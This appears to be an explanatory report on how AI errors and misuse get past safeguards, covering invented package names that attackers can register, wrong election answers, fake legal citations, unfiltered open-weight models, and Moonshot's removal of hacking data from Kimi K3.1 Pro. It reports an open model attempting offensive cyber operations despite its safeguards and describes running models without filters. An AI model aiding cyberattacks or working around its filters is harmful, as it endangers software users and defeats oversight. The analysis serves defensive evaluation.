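Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a language model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register most unused names, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the recommended name, and a programmer who follows the recommendation will then install it.

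Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open models were invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package |
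|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other because it gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

Open models seem to have improved a great deal, although DeepSeek V3.2 is the only one in the new test. It's less clear that commercial models have improved at all. The four in the new test average 4.4%, compared with 5.2% in the older study, but part of that difference comes from stricter checking. Churilov removed false alarms such as correct imports of modules whose names differ from their packages' names. In earlier versions of the paper, whose method was closer to the older study's, the same four models averaged 5.5%.

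All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These are only 5% of the 2,282 invented names, but they account for 42% of the times a model recommended an invented package. A short blocklist of these names could therefore catch a large share of such recommendations. An LLM judge might also treat these names as real and let them through.

Looking each name up in the registry works much better, but it misses names that have since been registered. About six months after the test, 25 of the 2,282 names belonged to newly registered packages. A lookup at that point would still have flagged 99% of the names, but it would have passed those 25, the only ones that could install anything. At least one of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. At least 23 other names that the models recommend had previously hosted malware. The uncaught share counts every error equally, but one malicious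 package can do far more damage than hundreds of failed installations.

### Chatbots on how to vote

A test of a finished product directly measures how often hallucinated or harmful text reaches users, because the testers see only what is left after any filters have run. It can't separate the model's error rate from the filters' recall.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good entered common search queries into each product. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated,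 compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

NPR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, which makes Claude, offered a partial explanation: part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. Proof News explained in 2024 that a company's chatbot and its developer interface can give different answers even when they run the same model, because the company adds safeguards to the chatbot. Results from a developer interface may therefore be closer to the model's own error rate than to what the chatbot's users see. They still matter to anyone whose app is built on that interface. If the web results were comparable, Claude's extra safeguards caught few of these errors.

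Some of the safeguards give the model better information but don't check its answer. In Anthropic's tests for the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of election questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. A model that skips the search has to rely on training data, which may contain last year's deadlines. But skipping the search on 5% to 8% of questions can't explain errors in a third of answers, so Claude either searched much less often in the nonprofit's test or made many mistakes even when it had search results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a more direct approach, supplying ChatGPT with voting rules that an outside organization compiles with state and local officials.

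In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have misled a voter. One chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. CyberScoop reports on 2026 tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which the error rates of two models had dropped to zero. But in the same tests, ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, which a filter that looks for false claims would not have caught.

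### Invented citations in court

A court filing with an invented citation has got past the model, any filter and the person who filed it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects legal decisions about such filings from around the world. His database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

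The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, but courts and readers may identify more of its cases later, so the drop from 376 is probably smaller than it looks. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," and largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

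The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. It also includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Citations to real cases that don't support the lawyer's claim are harder to notice than citations to invented cases, and HalluHard suggests that they make up a larger share of the errors once models can search. The number of new entries in the database could therefore fall faster than the number of bad citations.

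### Models that anyone can run without a filter

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter every answer. Open-weight models have downloadable weights, so users can run them on their own computers. The filter is then a separate program, and users decide whether to install it. Without a filter, $R$ is zero and the uncaught share equals the error rate.

The lack of a filter matters most for deliberate misuse. A bank that runs an open-weight model has good reason to filter its answers, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack does not. The model's training still limits that person, because it determines which requests the model refuses and what it is able to do.

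In a US government evaluation, the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. TechInformed reports that the evaluators tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. Constantin adds that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can improve the filter the same day.

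### Taking hacking data out of the training

Moonshot tried to deal with this by changing what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability grew during later training, even though nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the growth to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

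Moonshot also trained a version with this data left in, so the effect of removing it is measurable. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (another open model) | 85.7% |

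The data cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. A filter that stopped one in ten successful attempts would have lowered the score about as much. But a filter does nothing if an attacker runs the model without it, while the data cuts affect every copy.

The cuts had a small effect partly because they came late. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever security knowledge K3 had already gained. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining ability, since finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one. Excluding security-related material throughout training might have a larger effect, but Moonshot's comparison didn't test that. A developer also couldn't remove general programming data without making the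 model worse at programming.

Removing training data and filtering outputs can work together. If a company hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro behind a filter that stops three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, attacks would still succeed on about 20% of the tasks, compared with 23% for the version without the data cuts. Most of the protection would come from the filter, which wouldn't apply to anyone who downloaded the weights.

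Moonshot said it didn't want an open release to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, a more modest aim than making the model safe. It ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Removing data weakens the model for those teams as much as for attackers. A company that hosts a model can instead relax its filter for security teams whose identity it has checked.
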